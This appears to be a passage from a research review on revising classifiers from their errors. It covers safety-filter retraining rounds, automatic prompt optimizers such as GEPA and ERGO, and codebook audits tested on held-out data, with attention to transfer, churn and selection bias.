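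In their main experiment, Ziegler and colleagues controlled for differences in skill by randomly assigning each contractor a classifier each day, without revealing which one. The same people therefore tested the old and new versions over the same period. This design makes the doubling more convincing than a fall in the fooling rate from one round to the next. It doesn't remove the effect of the contractors' habits, though, because the final classifier had trained on examples from the same pool of contractors. A stricter test would use people who hadn't contributed to the training data and would also measure errors on ordinary inputs.

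### Revisions of safety classifiers in 2026

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) follows a commercial chatbot filter from the security company Sangfor through six rounds of retraining between April and June 2026. Each round begins when staff confirm that the filter handles a kind of harmful message badly. Language models then write about 4,000 examples, roughly half of them harmless. When the harmful subject is new, the harmless examples are about the same subject, so the filter can't succeed by blocking every message about it. A program selects the more useful examples and retrains the filter from its base model on all the examples selected so far.

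Three of the six rounds dealt with new harmful subjects. The table lists F1 scores on test sets drawn mostly from real customer traffic, along with the average over six public general-safety benchmarks.

| Filter version | Misinformation about territory | Misinformation about physical harm | Help with gambling | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.6 | 61.0 | 52.4 | 85.3 |
| After round 1 | 24.6 | 71.3 | 58.1 | 85.8 |
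| After round 2 (territory) | 99.0 | 70.0 | 55.5 | 85.2 |
| After round 3 (physical harm) | 98.9 | 99.2 | 60.0 | 86.2 |
| After round 4 (gambling) | 99.4 | 99.6 | 98.6 | 86.4 |
| After round 6 | 99.1 | 99.2 | 98.2 | 86.8 |

The corrections worked on new messages about the same subject and lasted through the later rounds, probably because the filter trained on all the earlier examples each time. But they helped very little with other subjects. Learning to recognise misinformation about territory did not help the filter recognise misinformation about physical harm, which required a separate round. After six rounds, scores on the general benchmarks had risen by only 1.5 points.

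On the gambling test set, the original filter caught 42.6% of harmful messages and wrongly flagged 17.8% of harmless ones. The revised filter caught 98.9% and wrongly flagged 1.5%. Ming and colleagues don't report the false-alarm rate across all customer traffic, which would matter more to most users.

Selection may also have favoured good results. A version needed an F1 score of at least 95 on the new threat before release, and the paper mentions no separate validation set for this decision, so the reported scores could be slightly too high. But luck can't explain a rise from 52 to 98.6. The six rounds are examples from 15 threats. The automatic process handled 14 of them, and Sangfor's staff took over the other after the process failed on it twice.

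One of their experiments tested whether training on errors alone is enough. For the gambling round, they trained a version on only the 2,080 examples that the old filter had got wrong or was unsure about. It caught 89.9% of harmful messages and flagged 8.8% of harmless ones. The released version, trained on the same examples plus 660 that the old filter had handled confidently, did better on both measures. A version trained on the full set of 4,000 caught 96.9% of harmful messages and flagged 2.0% of harmless ones. The errors-only set was the smallest, which may partly explain its poor result, but the comparison suggests that a classifier also needs examples it already gets right. All the examples were synthetic and about gambling, so the experiment doesn't compare errors with ordinary customer messages.

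Retraining can also push false alarms past an acceptable limit. In *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), a retrained safety classifier blocked too many safe items in four of five training runs. The researchers then added a probe, a small model that uses the classifier's internal state to estimate whether its decision is correct. With the probe, all five runs met the limit, catching 79% of unsafe items and blocking 3.3% of safe ones. But the retraining may not have been necessary. The old classifier with a probe had failed a check on 300 labelled examples, but it passed when the researchers tested it on 2,820 examples.

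## Prompts rewritten automatically from a language model's errors

To classify with a language model, a program adds each input to a prompt that lists the permitted labels and may include definitions, rules and solved examples. The model then writes a label.

A second language model, usually called the optimizer, can write the new prompt. It receives the current prompt and some examples that the classifier got wrong, and returns a revised prompt and an explanation of the errors. The revision is ordinary text, so people can see whether an error led to a general rule or only to an answer for that one example.

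### From ProTeGi to GEPA

*Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization* (Singh, Yadav and Blanco, 2026) traces the methods that rewrite prompts from errors back to ProTeGi, which Pryzant and colleagues published in 2023. ProTeGi tests a prompt on a small batch of training examples, has a language model summarise what went wrong, and edits the prompt accordingly. It maintains several versions at once and uses validation scores to choose which to keep. TextGrad (2024) also turns criticism into edits, but repeatedly revises a single version. Some other automatic methods don't examine errors. In APE, for example, a language model proposes many prompts and the program keeps the one that scores best.

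GEPA (2025) is the method that most recent papers try to beat. Its optimizer receives the full record of an attempt, including the model's reasoning and any tools it used, along with written feedback (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026, *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*). GEPA rewrites and merges prompts and keeps a varied pool of them. A prompt can stay in the pool because it does best on some examples, even if its average score is lower, which keeps the search from settling too early on one prompt.

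GEPA's optimizer reads only a few errors at a time. In *ESPO*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) estimate that with three random errors per round, it needs about 15 rounds for a 95% chance of seeing every recurring kind of error. Until then, it may add several rules for symptoms of the same problem. Singh and colleagues' method therefore collects all the errors first, sorts them into categories and writes advice once, for the most common ones. It drops any category that appears in only one problem, much as Wu and colleagues in 2004 kept only the rules that corrected enough cases. On six reasoning and question-answering benchmarks with GPT-4.1-mini, the method averaged 69.1%, against 67.7% for GEPA and 66.1% for a plain instruction to think step by step. It used about a third as many tokens as GEPA during the prompt search.

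### One loop step by step

Cui and colleagues call their error-driven loop ERGO, short for Error-Guided Optimization. It starts from an instruction to choose exactly one label from a list. The program shuffles the development set once and cuts it into non-overlapping batches of 20. In each round, the optimizer diagnoses the results on the next batch and rewrites the whole prompt, including its solved examples. The program then scores the new prompt on the validation set.

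If a batch contains no errors, the prompt stays the same. After at most ten rounds, the program takes the version with the highest validation score, which may not be the last one, and runs it on a separate test set of between 157 and 698 examples. Because each batch is new, the optimizer can't keep correcting the same mistakes, and each batch first tests the current rules on a few new examples.

The rule that companies belong under "human beings" in TREC came from the third round of one run. The optimizer's wording also covered other organisations, bands and teams, and the rule corrected more than 25 test questions across the five runs. In all five, ERGO's prompts also correctly classified questions about an army and Winston Churchill's political party, while GEPA's prompts put both under "entities" every time. GEPA produced a related rule, but it covered only organisations that had done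 something.

Not every category gained. The table compares ERGO on TREC with a prompt that contains 20 varied examples and no rules written from errors.

| Kind of answer | 20 varied examples | ERGO |
|---|---|---|
| Human beings | 89.9% | 95.4% |
| Descriptions | 89.2% | 92.8% |
| Entities | 81.2% | 82.2% |
| Numeric values | 99.8% | 98.8% |
| Locations | 85.5% | 82.2% |
| Abbreviations | 91.1% | 86.7% |

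The last three rows compare ERGO with a different prompt, not with its own starting point, so they don't necessarily show regressions. The examples may have shown more clearly what counts as a location. The loss on abbreviations may also be only two answers, since the two percentages fit 41 and 39 correct out of 45.

The company rule helps only with questions labelled by TREC's convention. It improves classification of new TREC questions, but it would cause errors in a collection where companies are labelled "entities".

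### An average that rests on two tasks

Cui and colleagues report an average gain of 5.67 points over the starting prompt in 200 runs. They count five classifying models but name only four, whose gains average 4.6 points. Almost all of the gain with Claude Sonnet 4.5 came from two of the eight tasks. (The starting scores below come from a separate set of runs, in which ERGO's scores differed from these by at most half a point.)

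| Task | Categories | Starting prompt | 20 random examples | ERGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC (questions) | 6 | 71.9% | 87.8% | 90.0% |
| Ethos (hate speech) | 2 | 63.4% | 85.6% | 88.1% |
| CLINC150 (requests to an assistant) | 150 | 92.7% | 93.0% | 94.4% |
| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | 2 | 91.4% | 93.2% | 92.8% |
| RTE (whether one text implies another) | 2 | 93.1% | 91.8% | 93.2% |
| 20 Newsgroups (topics) | 20 | 67.6% | 69.9% | 66.8% |
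| Yahoo Answers (topics) | 10 | 72.8% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| MASSIVE (requests to an assistant) | 60 | 89.4% | 90.1% | 87.8% |

On the other six tasks, gains and losses cancel out. TREC and Ethos had the most to gain because their label names alone misdescribe the categories. Twenty random examples also corrected most of the resulting misunderstanding, so the two approaches tie on average.

This pattern also helps interpret Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that prompt optimization is a coin flip. ERGO's prompts beat the starting prompt in 61% of individual runs, which is not much better than chance. Its average gain is still clearly positive because the two big successes gained around 20 points each, while the failures lost only 1 or 2. A team with a single task can't rely on that average and has to test on fresh examples whether its own task is one of the few that gain a lot.

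Cui and colleagues found that rounds after the first made little difference. The average was 85.2% after one round, 85.4% after five and 85.5% after ten, and the differences were not significant. The loop therefore learned most of what it could from its first 20 labelled examples.

The choice of model mattered more. When each model wrote its own rules, Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 51.4% to 84.7% on TREC, but Mistral Large 3 rose only from 58.6% to 60.0% and Gemma 3 27B stayed at about 41%. Mistral and Gemma may have failed either to find the company rule or to apply it. Testing them with Sonnet's prompts would help show which, but the researchers tried those prompts only on Haiku, where they did about as well as Haiku's own.

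### When errors share a cause

Cui and colleagues argue that error-driven rules work when the errors reflect a recurring distinction, a short rule can express it, and the rule does little damage elsewhere. TREC meets all three conditions. The three most frequent confusions between labels accounted for 61% of the errors made with the 20 varied examples, and a single convention explained many of them.

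Errors can also share a cause even when they involve different pairs of labels. In CLINC150, the three most frequent confusions made up only 22% of errors, but many of the rarer ones mixed up requests to change something with requests for information. For example, setting a reminder and checking a reminder have different labels. ERGO learned this distinction from one error and applied it to reminders, calendars and bank accounts. It made 125 errors over five runs, compared with 157 for the varied examples. Twenty examples can illustrate only 13% of the 150 categories, so a rule has a clear advantage.

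On Ethos, the loop built its definition of hate speech in stages. A text had to target people for their identity and threaten or dehumanise them, so swearing alone did not count. Two later rounds added exceptions, for example that occupation and economic status are not protected characteristics. The definition describes how the people who labelled Ethos made their decisions, and Cui and colleagues caution that other hate speech collections may need different rules. The definition also made the classifier miss some gendered slurs that GEPA's broader definition caught.

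On 20 Newsgroups, Yahoo Answers and MASSIVE, the three most frequent confusions made up only 17% to 18% of errors, and the rest had no common explanation. ERGO's rules relied on keywords, which caused errors where topics overlapped. In MASSIVE, all the methods confused the same labels, such as turning lights on and turning them up, so some of these errors may come from ambiguous labels that no prompt could fix.

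The researchers tested this account on six more datasets, and the results support it only weakly. As they expected, ERGO had no advantage on the three datasets where errors were scattered. But it also failed to come first on the three where errors were concentrated, so its lack of advantage on the scattered ones is little evidence for the account. One of the concentrated datasets, a set of film reviews, has only two labels, so every error is a confusion between the same pair, and the errors count as concentrated whatever their cause. Researchers therefore need to read the errors, not just count the confused labels, to see whether they have the same explanation.

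### How much of the gain reaches new examples

ERGO's papers-and-tables averages come from test scores, so they don't show how far the scores seen during tuning would have misled its developers. Mitra and Mahmud (2026) measured both kinds of score in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*. Their optimizer, GPT-5, revised prompts for two smaller models over at most three rounds. From the second round on, it also received a list of every example where its previous revision had turned a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong. The list included validation examples, so the validation set also served as development data. Mitra and Mahmud used the test examples only at the end.

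In 17 runs that produced a revised prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on validation and 5.2 points on the test. The transfer ratio (test gain divided by validation gain) is 66%. The paper also gives 61% in places, but its individual results support 66%. Outcomes varied widely, and only the hearsay and exam tasks are close to ordinary classification.

| Task and model | Validation gain | Test gain | Test examples repaired | Test examples broken |
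|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearsay, GPT-4o-mini | +12.0 | −2.0 | 8 | 9 |
| Hearsay, GPT-4.1 Mini | +20.0 | +2.0 | 7 | 6 |
| Exam questions in six subjects, GPT-4o-mini | +5.5 | +2.0 | 31 | 23 |
| Competition maths, GPT-4.1 Mini | +6.2 | −3.3 | 3 | 4 |
| Following format instructions, GPT-4.1 Mini | +14.3 | +23.8 | 12 | 2 |
| Removing private details, GPT-4.1 Mini | +23.3 | +26.3 | 10 | 0 |

The ratio of 0.66 depends heavily on the last two rows. Without them, the average gains would be 6.4 points on validation and 2.5 on the test, a ratio of 0.40. That lower ratio is not a fair estimate of transfer, because it leaves out the best results.

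The hearsay task is to decide whether a statement counts as hearsay under American evidence law. The optimizer wrote a sensible-looking six-step procedure for GPT-4.1 Mini, covering questions such as whether someone made the statement outside court and what it is supposed to prove. Validation accuracy rose from 76% to 96%, but the validation set had only 25 examples, so this was a gain of five answers. On the 49 test examples, the number of correct answers rose only from 35 to 36.

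The test set is also too small to show that the revisions were useless. For GPT-4o-mini, 17 test answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If each change was equally likely to fix an answer or break one, chance alone would typically produce a net difference of about four answers, or 8 points, so the measured loss of one answer is compatible with a moderate gain or loss. Ten further runs with this model, all continued from the same first revision, give stronger evidence that revising didn't help. On average, their test accuracy ended more than 5 points below that of the starting prompt, although validation accuracy had risen. But these runs used the same 49 test questions, so they don't show how the prompts would do on a larger set.

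In five of the nine combinations of task and model, churn was at least five times the net change. Some churn occurs even without a revision. When Mitra and Mahmud ran the same prompt twice on the 42 format-instruction examples, one answer changed from right to wrong. With a revised prompt, ten did, so most of the churn in that case probably came from the revision. Telling the optimizer which answers its last revision had repaired or broken reduced churn on the development examples from 5.2 to 3.1 per round but did not improve test accuracy.

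They also gave the optimizer access to the test examples, in a separate check with an earlier version of the method. Without that access, accuracy on the 64 hearsay test questions rose from 68.8% to 73.4%, a gain of three correct answers. With it, accuracy rose to 95.3%, a gain of 17, so access to the test errors added 22 points.

### Rules that are too narrow

Prompts can fail on new examples because the optimizer fills them with rules for single cases. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *TextReg* with a counting task. An instruction to list each item before counting applies to every input, while an instruction to count tomatoes as vegetables applies to very few. They tuned prompts on logic puzzles with three objects and tested them on puzzles with five or seven, and did something similar with school maths problems. They also tested the prompts on different models from the one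 used for tuning, so both the examples and the classifier had changed.

TextGrad's prompts scored lower than a plain instruction to think step by step in 14 of 24 combinations of model and dataset. Fu and colleagues' method adds two safeguards. It discards proposed corrections that fit only one case, and it has the optimizer shorten or generalise the prompt when it grows longer or narrower. With these safeguards, the prompts scored lower than the plain instruction in only two combinations. The tasks required reasoning, and the models had only about 4 to 8 billion parameters. The safeguards might help less with a classifier whose errors come from a hidden labelling convention.

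Length alone does not seem to be the cause. Liu and colleagues capped the length of GEPA's prompts, which shortened them by 38% but left average accuracy at 71%. The content the optimizer adds may matter more. Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, compared thousands of successive prompts and tested 60 possible links between a type of edit and a change in accuracy. After correcting for the number of tests, they found only two significant links, both on tasks that require following steps in order. Adding redundant information was associated with a loss of about 6 points, and adding instructions for the model to monitor its own reasoning was associated with a gain of about 6. These are correlations from past runs, so the edits may not have caused the changes.

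In an extreme case, the optimizer copies the answers. Lumer and colleagues used GEPA to improve an AI agent that searches documents and writes reports with citations. The agent is not a classifier, but the test is stricter than most because no topic appears in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. On a scale from 0 to 1, the quality score rose by 0.202 on 24 validation tasks and by 0.079 on 500 test tasks. In two repeat runs, the validation gains were 0.290 and 0.147, and the corresponding test gains were 0.130 and 0.112. The test gains in the three runs were therefore 39%, 45% and 76% of the validation gains, so a single run would have been a poor guide to how much of a validation gain to expect on new topics.

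Nearly half the words in the first run's winning prompt came from sections that paired training questions with their answers. These answers should not have inflated the validation score, because the validation questions covered other topics. They did not help even on the 24 training questions they came from, where the prompt gained 0.090, about the same as on new topics. Lumer and colleagues attribute the inflation to choosing the best of several prompts on 24 tasks with noisy scores, a selection bias that affects any small validation set. The copied answers were overfitting to the training examples, but their main effect was to make the prompt longer.

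### Whether reading the errors is what helps

Methods that rewrite prompts from errors also try many prompts and keep the best, and this selection can improve a classifier by itself. Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, separated the effect of selection from that of using errors by testing a method that doesn't use errors. A language model writes a prompt from a few random examples and their answers, and a program scores the prompt on validation data. The program repeats this process and keeps the best prompt.

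On six tasks with GPT-4.1-mini, this simple search and GEPA both averaged 61.1%, up from 50.2% for the starting prompt, but the simple search used fewer than half as many trial runs. GEPA was 6 points ahead on questions that require facts from several documents and almost 5 points ahead on a set of maths problems, while the simple search led on tasks such as checking factual claims and removing private details. Its win on claim checking came only after Chen gave it a larger budget, because it had done badly with the usual one. The scores come from single runs, and most of the tasks are not classification, so the audit is a reason to include such a control but does not show whether reading errors helps in general.

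Chen's results also show how unreliable a small validation set can be. On the format-instruction task, the chosen prompt scored 96.7% on validation and 51.5% on the test. Some of that gap may be due to harder test examples, which can't be ruled out because Chen doesn't report the starting prompt's validation score. On the maths problems, extending the search raised validation accuracy but lowered test accuracy. The test set stayed the same, so harder questions can't explain that drop, though chance could, since it comes from a single run.

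Liu and colleagues' ESPO tries to improve both error analysis and prompt selection. Its optimizer reads all the training errors at once and groups them into three to seven patterns. It then writes candidate prompts in several ways, including by merging or removing rules. To choose among them, the program draws 20 random samples, with repeats, from 30 validation examples and takes the prompt that wins most often. On seven benchmarks, ESPO averaged 74.7% and GEPA 70.9%.

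However, both methods started from deliberately bad prompts, with an average accuracy of 31%. One prompt told the model to lean towards "negative" when judging tweets, and another told it to refuse to answer. Recovering from such a prompt is much easier than improving a reasonable one. With Gemma 3 12B, the starting prompt already classified 67.2% of tweets correctly, and ESPO raised this to only 71.2%.

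Liu and colleagues also tested the parts of ESPO separately on tweets, with Claude Sonnet 4.5. GEPA scored 68.6%. Adding only the full reading of errors raised this to 70.6%, and adding only the new way of choosing prompts raised it to 72.2%. All the parts together reached 74.8%. With 500 test tweets, each score has a margin of error of about 4 points, so it is uncertain how much each part contributes. Two experiments that appear to use the same settings, with full error reading but no resampling, scored 70.6% and 73.8%, a difference almost as large as the effects being measured.

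The best evidence that the content of the feedback matters comes from the research agent. Lumer and colleagues ran GEPA with feedback that listed separate problems, such as a broken link or a source that did not support the claim, and then with only an overall score. The agent's score on new topics rose by 0.075 with the itemised feedback and fell by 0.021 with the overall score alone. There were only two runs of each kind, but the result is plausible, since an optimizer is unlikely to write a rule about broken links if the feedback doesn't include them.

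The useful rules in the winning prompt were simple, such as giving the answer first and checking that a cited page supports the claim. When Lumer and colleagues removed the copied answers and kept these rules, the prompt retained 0.047 of the 0.083 gain on 100 test tasks, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. They describe the shortened prompt as a recipe a practitioner could have written by hand. But they took it from the optimizer's finished prompt, so the experiment doesn't show that a person reading the same errors would have found those rules.

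## Codebooks revised by people and tested on sealed data

Automatic methods such as ERGO assume the reference labels are right and search for wording that reproduces them. Researchers who need labels for a study, such as political scientists counting violent events or clinicians extracting facts from patient records, can't assume that. They write their definitions and rules in a codebook, which human coders apply to the texts. Many now also give the codebook to a language model, because it can label far more texts than people can. When the model's labels differ from the human ones, the researchers read the disagreements and may revise the codebook.

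Human coders fill the gaps in a codebook through training and discussion, and they don't always write down what they agreed. A language model has only the written text. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) gives the example of a codebook for politicians' statements after European summits. After several rounds of training, its original coders reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43.

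### Model, rule or label

When a model and a human coder disagree, the model may have misapplied a clear rule, the rule may be vague or contradictory, or the human label may be wrong. *A software pipeline for medical information extraction with large language models* describes a system for reading cancer reports. A review of the system's errors found that some reference labels were wrong, and correcting them raised the measured accuracy to 88% without any change to the system. One report listed the edge of the removed tissue as free of cancer but put the tumour less than 1 mm away, which doctors often count as not free. No model can reliably label such a case correctly until the codebook specifies which definition applies.

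When a model and a person label a text differently, people often disagree with each other about it too. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 language models and three doctoral students apply the same codebooks to texts from 14 political science studies. In the seven studies where the students agreed most, the models matched a student's label about 89% of the time when the other two students agreed with each other, and about 66% when they didn't.

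Early attempts to improve codebooks from errors achieved little. In *Automated Annotation with Generative AI Requires Validation* (2023), Pangakis, Wolken and Fasching used GPT-4 on 27 labelling tasks and revised each codebook at most once. Accuracy usually rose modestly on the texts whose errors had guided the revisions, although they warn that such a retest overfits. In a later version, *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (2024), Pangakis and Wolken revised prompts using 250 texts per task, tested them on 1,000 others, and concluded that revising prompts by hand helped only marginally. Both studies treated the human labels as correct, so some revisions may have targeted errors that better wording couldn't fix.

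### An audit in five steps

Tai and Li's method identifies the cause of an error pattern before anyone changes the codebook. They tested it on a codebook that sorts news reports of political violence in Pakistan into 12 classes, with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B as the labelling model. The development set had 573 reports.

The first step is to screen the classes by precision (P), recall (R) and F1, which equals 2PR / (P + R) and ranges from 0 to 1. The class "Other", for events that fit nowhere else, had clearly the lowest F1, at 0.404, with a precision of 0.39 and a recall of 0.42. The screen also selects the class with the largest gap between precision and recall, if the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. That class was "government attack on civilians", with a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.46.

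The second step uses a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often the model gives each label to documents of each class. Of the 50 "Other" reports, the model labelled 21 correctly and put 15 under "assassination". It also put 13 riot reports under "Other".

In the third step, researchers read five documents from each major error pattern, or up to ten if the cause is unclear, and assign each case to one of four sources:

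- **Model error:** the codebook clearly supports the reference label.
- **Label problem:** the codebook clearly supports the model's answer, or similar documents have different reference labels.
- **Codebook defect:** the rules are incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory, and clearer wording would fix them without changing the concept.
- **Open question of substance:** the codebook gives no basis for a decision, so an expert would have to add a new criterion.

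The codebook is revised only if it has a defect and the same problem appears in most of the documents reviewed. Reviewers found two such defects. The entry for "Other" defined the label as little more than whatever didn't fit elsewhere. The entry for assassination required deliberate targeting, but a note under it applied the label whenever someone found a body with bullet wounds.

The fourth step is to revise the codebook one entry at a time. The new entry for "Other" covered reports that say too little about the attacker and the target, and events that belong to no other class, as when old munitions injure someone. Under the new note on assassination, a body with bullet wounds counted only if the report showed that someone had singled out the victim. Tai and Li used only the development set to decide which entries to revise and in what order.

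The fifth step is to test every version on held-out documents without using the results to make revisions. *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction in Behavioral Health* gives clinicians the same advice. Not every project follows this advice. In *A human-LLM collaborative annotation approach for screening articles on precision oncology*, the team revised its prompt using errors from one set. It also scored a second set in every round and stopped when the results were good enough, so the final score on the second set could be too high.

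### Results on the held-out reports

Tai and Li tested the political-violence codebook on 1,045 held-out reports.

| Class | Development F1, before and after | Held-out F1, before and after | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other | 0.404 → 0.569 | 0.429 → 0.535 | 0.65 |
| Riot | 0.667 → 0.764 | 0.725 → 0.771 | 0.47 |
| Assassination | 0.621 → 0.686 | 0.746 → 0.779 | 0.51 |
| Average of all 12 classes (macro F1) | 0.720 → 0.753 | 0.731 → 0.734 | 0.09 |

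About two thirds of the gain on "Other" carried over to new reports, and the gain on new reports is unlikely to be due to chance (95% interval 0.031 to 0.185). The model also classified riots better, although nobody had edited their codebook entry, because it put fewer of them under "Other". The gain for assassination on new reports could be due to chance.

The average over all classes hardly changed because small losses in other classes cancelled most of these gains. The largest loss was in government attacks on civilians, where the model recognised about 26 of 78 held-out reports with the original codebook and 20 with the revised one.

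Tai and Li aimed for about 100 held-out documents per class, which is usually enough to detect the improvement from a revision that fixes an error affecting 8% of the class and introduces no new errors.

They also checked whether the model was using the written definitions or just guessing from the class names. When they replaced the names with codes, F1 for the "Other" class on the development set was 0.235 with the original codebook and 0.416 with the revised one, so the new wording helped even without the class names.

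Training a model on labelled examples may raise the average score more than revising the codebook. On the development reports, a Mistral 7B model that other researchers had trained for this task averaged 0.787, compared with 0.753 for Llama with the revised codebook. But the Mistral model scored only 0.232 on "Other", compared with Llama's 0.569. The comparison gives the revised codebook an advantage, because Tai and Li used errors from these same reports to write it.

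### The class left unrevised

The category for government attacks on civilians had the second-lowest score, but Tai and Li left its codebook entry unchanged. The model most often confused these attacks with attacks on armed groups, and the reviewers found nearly identical reports with different reference labels. A report of police destroying four hideouts of a Taliban commander was labeled an attack on civilians, while a report of helicopters destroying three militant hideouts was labeled an attack on an armed group. A rule written to reproduce both labels could raise F1 by copying the coders' inconsistency.

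The original coders may instead have followed an unwritten rule that separated bombing fighters from demolishing property. Of the six examples that Tai and Li print, all three labelled as attacks on armed groups describe air strikes, and none of the three labelled as attacks on civilians mentions aircraft. Six examples are too few to confirm such a rule, but they show how hard it can be to tell an inconsistent label from an unrecorded convention. Under the audit, either finding would rule out a simple rewording. Experts on the conflict would have to decide whether the rule belongs in the codebook.

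### A better average on a balanced sample

The second test used the codebook for European summit statements, which has four categories: claiming credit, sharing credit, shifting blame and merely describing. Llama used "descriptive" too often, and 29 of the 70 development statements it labeled that way belonged in other categories. The reviewers traced this to a contradiction in the codebook. One passage listed statements that Europe "must" or "should" do something as descriptive, while another allowed politicians to claim credit for future actions. Tai and Li added two sentences saying that the deciding factor is whether the statement credits a specific actor.

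On 321 held-out statements, macro F1 rose from 0.651 to 0.679, a slightly larger gain than on the development set. F1 rose from 0.589 to 0.653 for sharing credit but fell from 0.623 to 0.605 for descriptive statements.

This sample contains far fewer descriptive statements than the full collection, where they make up 60.5%. With the revised codebook, the model recognised 59 of 100 descriptive statements, down from 67, while recall in the other three categories rose by 5 to 11 points. Weighted by how common each category is in the full collection, these changes lower overall accuracy by 0.5 to 3 points. A loss of that size could be chance, but there is no sign of an overall gain. The revision may still be worthwhile for a researcher who studies credit claims and cares mainly about the rarer categories.

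### A revision that helps one model and harms another

Tai and Li repeated both tests with Google's Gemma 4 31B. The revisions to the political-violence codebook also raised Gemma's held-out F1, by 0.052 for "Other" and 0.080 for riots. The result was different for the summit codebook, where Gemma's main error was to treat credit shared between a government and its partners as credit for the government alone. Tai and Li added a rule for joint credit and tested it on both models.

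| Revision | Model | Change in macro F1, development | Change in macro F1, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule on descriptive statements, from Llama's errors | Llama | +0.023 | +0.029 |
| Rule on descriptive statements, from Llama's errors | Gemma | +0.017 | −0.004 |
| Rule on joint credit, from Gemma's errors | Gemma | −0.030 | +0.018 |
| Rule on joint credit, from Gemma's errors | Llama | +0.024 | −0.035 |

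Llama had not shared Gemma's tendency and applied the new rule too broadly, which cancelled the gain from the first revision and left Llama slightly below its score with the original codebook. In three of the four rows, the development and held-out scores moved in opposite directions, so 172 development statements were too few to predict even whether a revision would help. Most of these changes are small enough to be chance, but Llama's held-out loss from the joint-credit rule is too large for that.

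Weaker models may also have trouble with longer instructions. When Nakamura and colleagues clarified one of their codebooks, most recent models agreed more closely with the human coders, but Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B agreed less.

### Sealed hospital notes without reference labels

Murin (2026) also used sealed data in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema*, but measured agreement between prompts, not accuracy. A language model used three differently worded prompts to extract the same information from hospital discharge summaries, including 17 items to mark "yes", "no" or "not documented". An automatic loop rewrote the one prompt whose answers systematically disagreed with those from the other two. In two rounds on 150 notes, it cut the targeted disagreements from 547 to 75.

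Murin then froze the prompts and ran them once on 150 sealed notes. The median agreement between prompts was 0.70 on both sets of notes, measured by Cohen's kappa, which also corrects for chance. The median was 0.65 on a later sample of 5,000 notes.

The small gap suggests the prompts are stable, but all three can agree on a wrong answer, and nobody had labelled the notes by hand. A third of the comparisons were between the two prompts that the loop never changed. Murin also didn't run the original prompts on the sealed notes, so the result doesn't show how much the rewriting improved agreement on new notes.

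In 69% of the disagreements between prompts in Murin's later samples, one prompt produced "no" and another "not documented", so the main difficulty was telling an explicit denial from no mention at all. Merging those two answers would remove these disagreements, but it would also discard a distinction that some users need. The answer for the main reason for admission depended more on the model than on the prompt's wording. Switching between a small and a large GPT-5.4 model changed that answer on almost half of the notes, while switching prompts on the large model changed it on about one in eight.

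### Sending experts to the contested cases

The audit needs reference labels to find errors, and new projects have few such labels. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used disagreement between models instead. They studied mathematics tutoring sessions, in which each remark by a tutor gets one of 30 labels. Two education experts had spent six months developing the codebook and had labelled 4,032 remarks in the process.

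The researchers went back to the first version of the codebook and had six language models apply it to 6,595 other remarks. They used the remarks the models disagreed on most to get the experts' help in three ways. The experts edited a language model's proposed revisions, answered its questions about unclear rules, or labelled the contested remarks and explained their reasons. In the last two cases, a language model rewrote the codebook from what the experts had written. The table gives the accuracy of the six models' combined labels on the 4,032 remarks, using the best variant of each method.

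| Codebook | Time per expert | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First version | – | 53.4% |
| Revised by a language model alone | none | 53.1% |
| Experts edit proposed revisions | 0.9 hours | 53.7% |
| Experts answer questions | 3.0 hours | 60.5% |
| Experts label contested remarks and give reasons | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
| Experts' own final version | about 300 hours for the whole project | 57.8% |

Editing the proposals achieved almost nothing. The language model had written them with no information about which side of a disputed boundary the experts would choose. Labels with reasons supplied that information, and they helped most on the ten labels on which the models disagreed most. The average F1 on those ten, weighted by how common each label was, rose from 0.295 to 0.568.

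The 2.8 hours came after six months of work, so they don't show that a new team could skip those months. The test remarks were also new to the revision process but not to the experts, who had labelled them earlier. The experts' reasons could reflect conventions they had settled on during that labelling. Their own final codebook should have had an even greater advantage, since they developed it while labelling the test remarks, yet it scored 7 points lower. This may be because they didn't revisit agreed labels when the rules changed, so the final codebook may contradict some older labels.

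The study also had no control group in which the experts explained their labels for randomly chosen remarks, so it can't show that choosing contested cases was better than choosing ordinary ones. It does support asking experts for reasons, but it covers only one project with two experts.

### What a better held-out score does not prove

A higher held-out score means the model reproduces the reference labels more closely, but those labels may reflect one person's reading of the codebook. *CALICO* (Yuan, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two trained coders who had rated the intimacy of users' messages to an AI companion. The coders gave the same rating only 34.8% of the time. An automatic optimizer revised the prompt separately for each coder, using that coder's labels, and the researchers tested both prompts on 35 held-out messages that both coders had rated.

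| Prompt revised from | Accuracy against coder A | Accuracy against coder B |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A's labels | 75.2% | 41.0% |
| Coder B's labels | 51.4% | 71.4% |

Each prompt did well on new messages only when scored against the coder whose labels had shaped it. A team with one coder would have seen a large, real gain on held-out data and could have wrongly concluded that its definition of intimacy had improved.

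Tai and Li acknowledge the same limit in their own results. Whether an unexplained killing should count as an assassination depends on what a study is meant to measure. Their revision moves such cases to "Other", which would lower a count of assassinations. The definition's requirement of deliberate targeting supports that choice, but the F1 score can't show whether it is right. They suggest having independent people apply both versions of a codebook, which would show whether the new wording also helps human coders agree.

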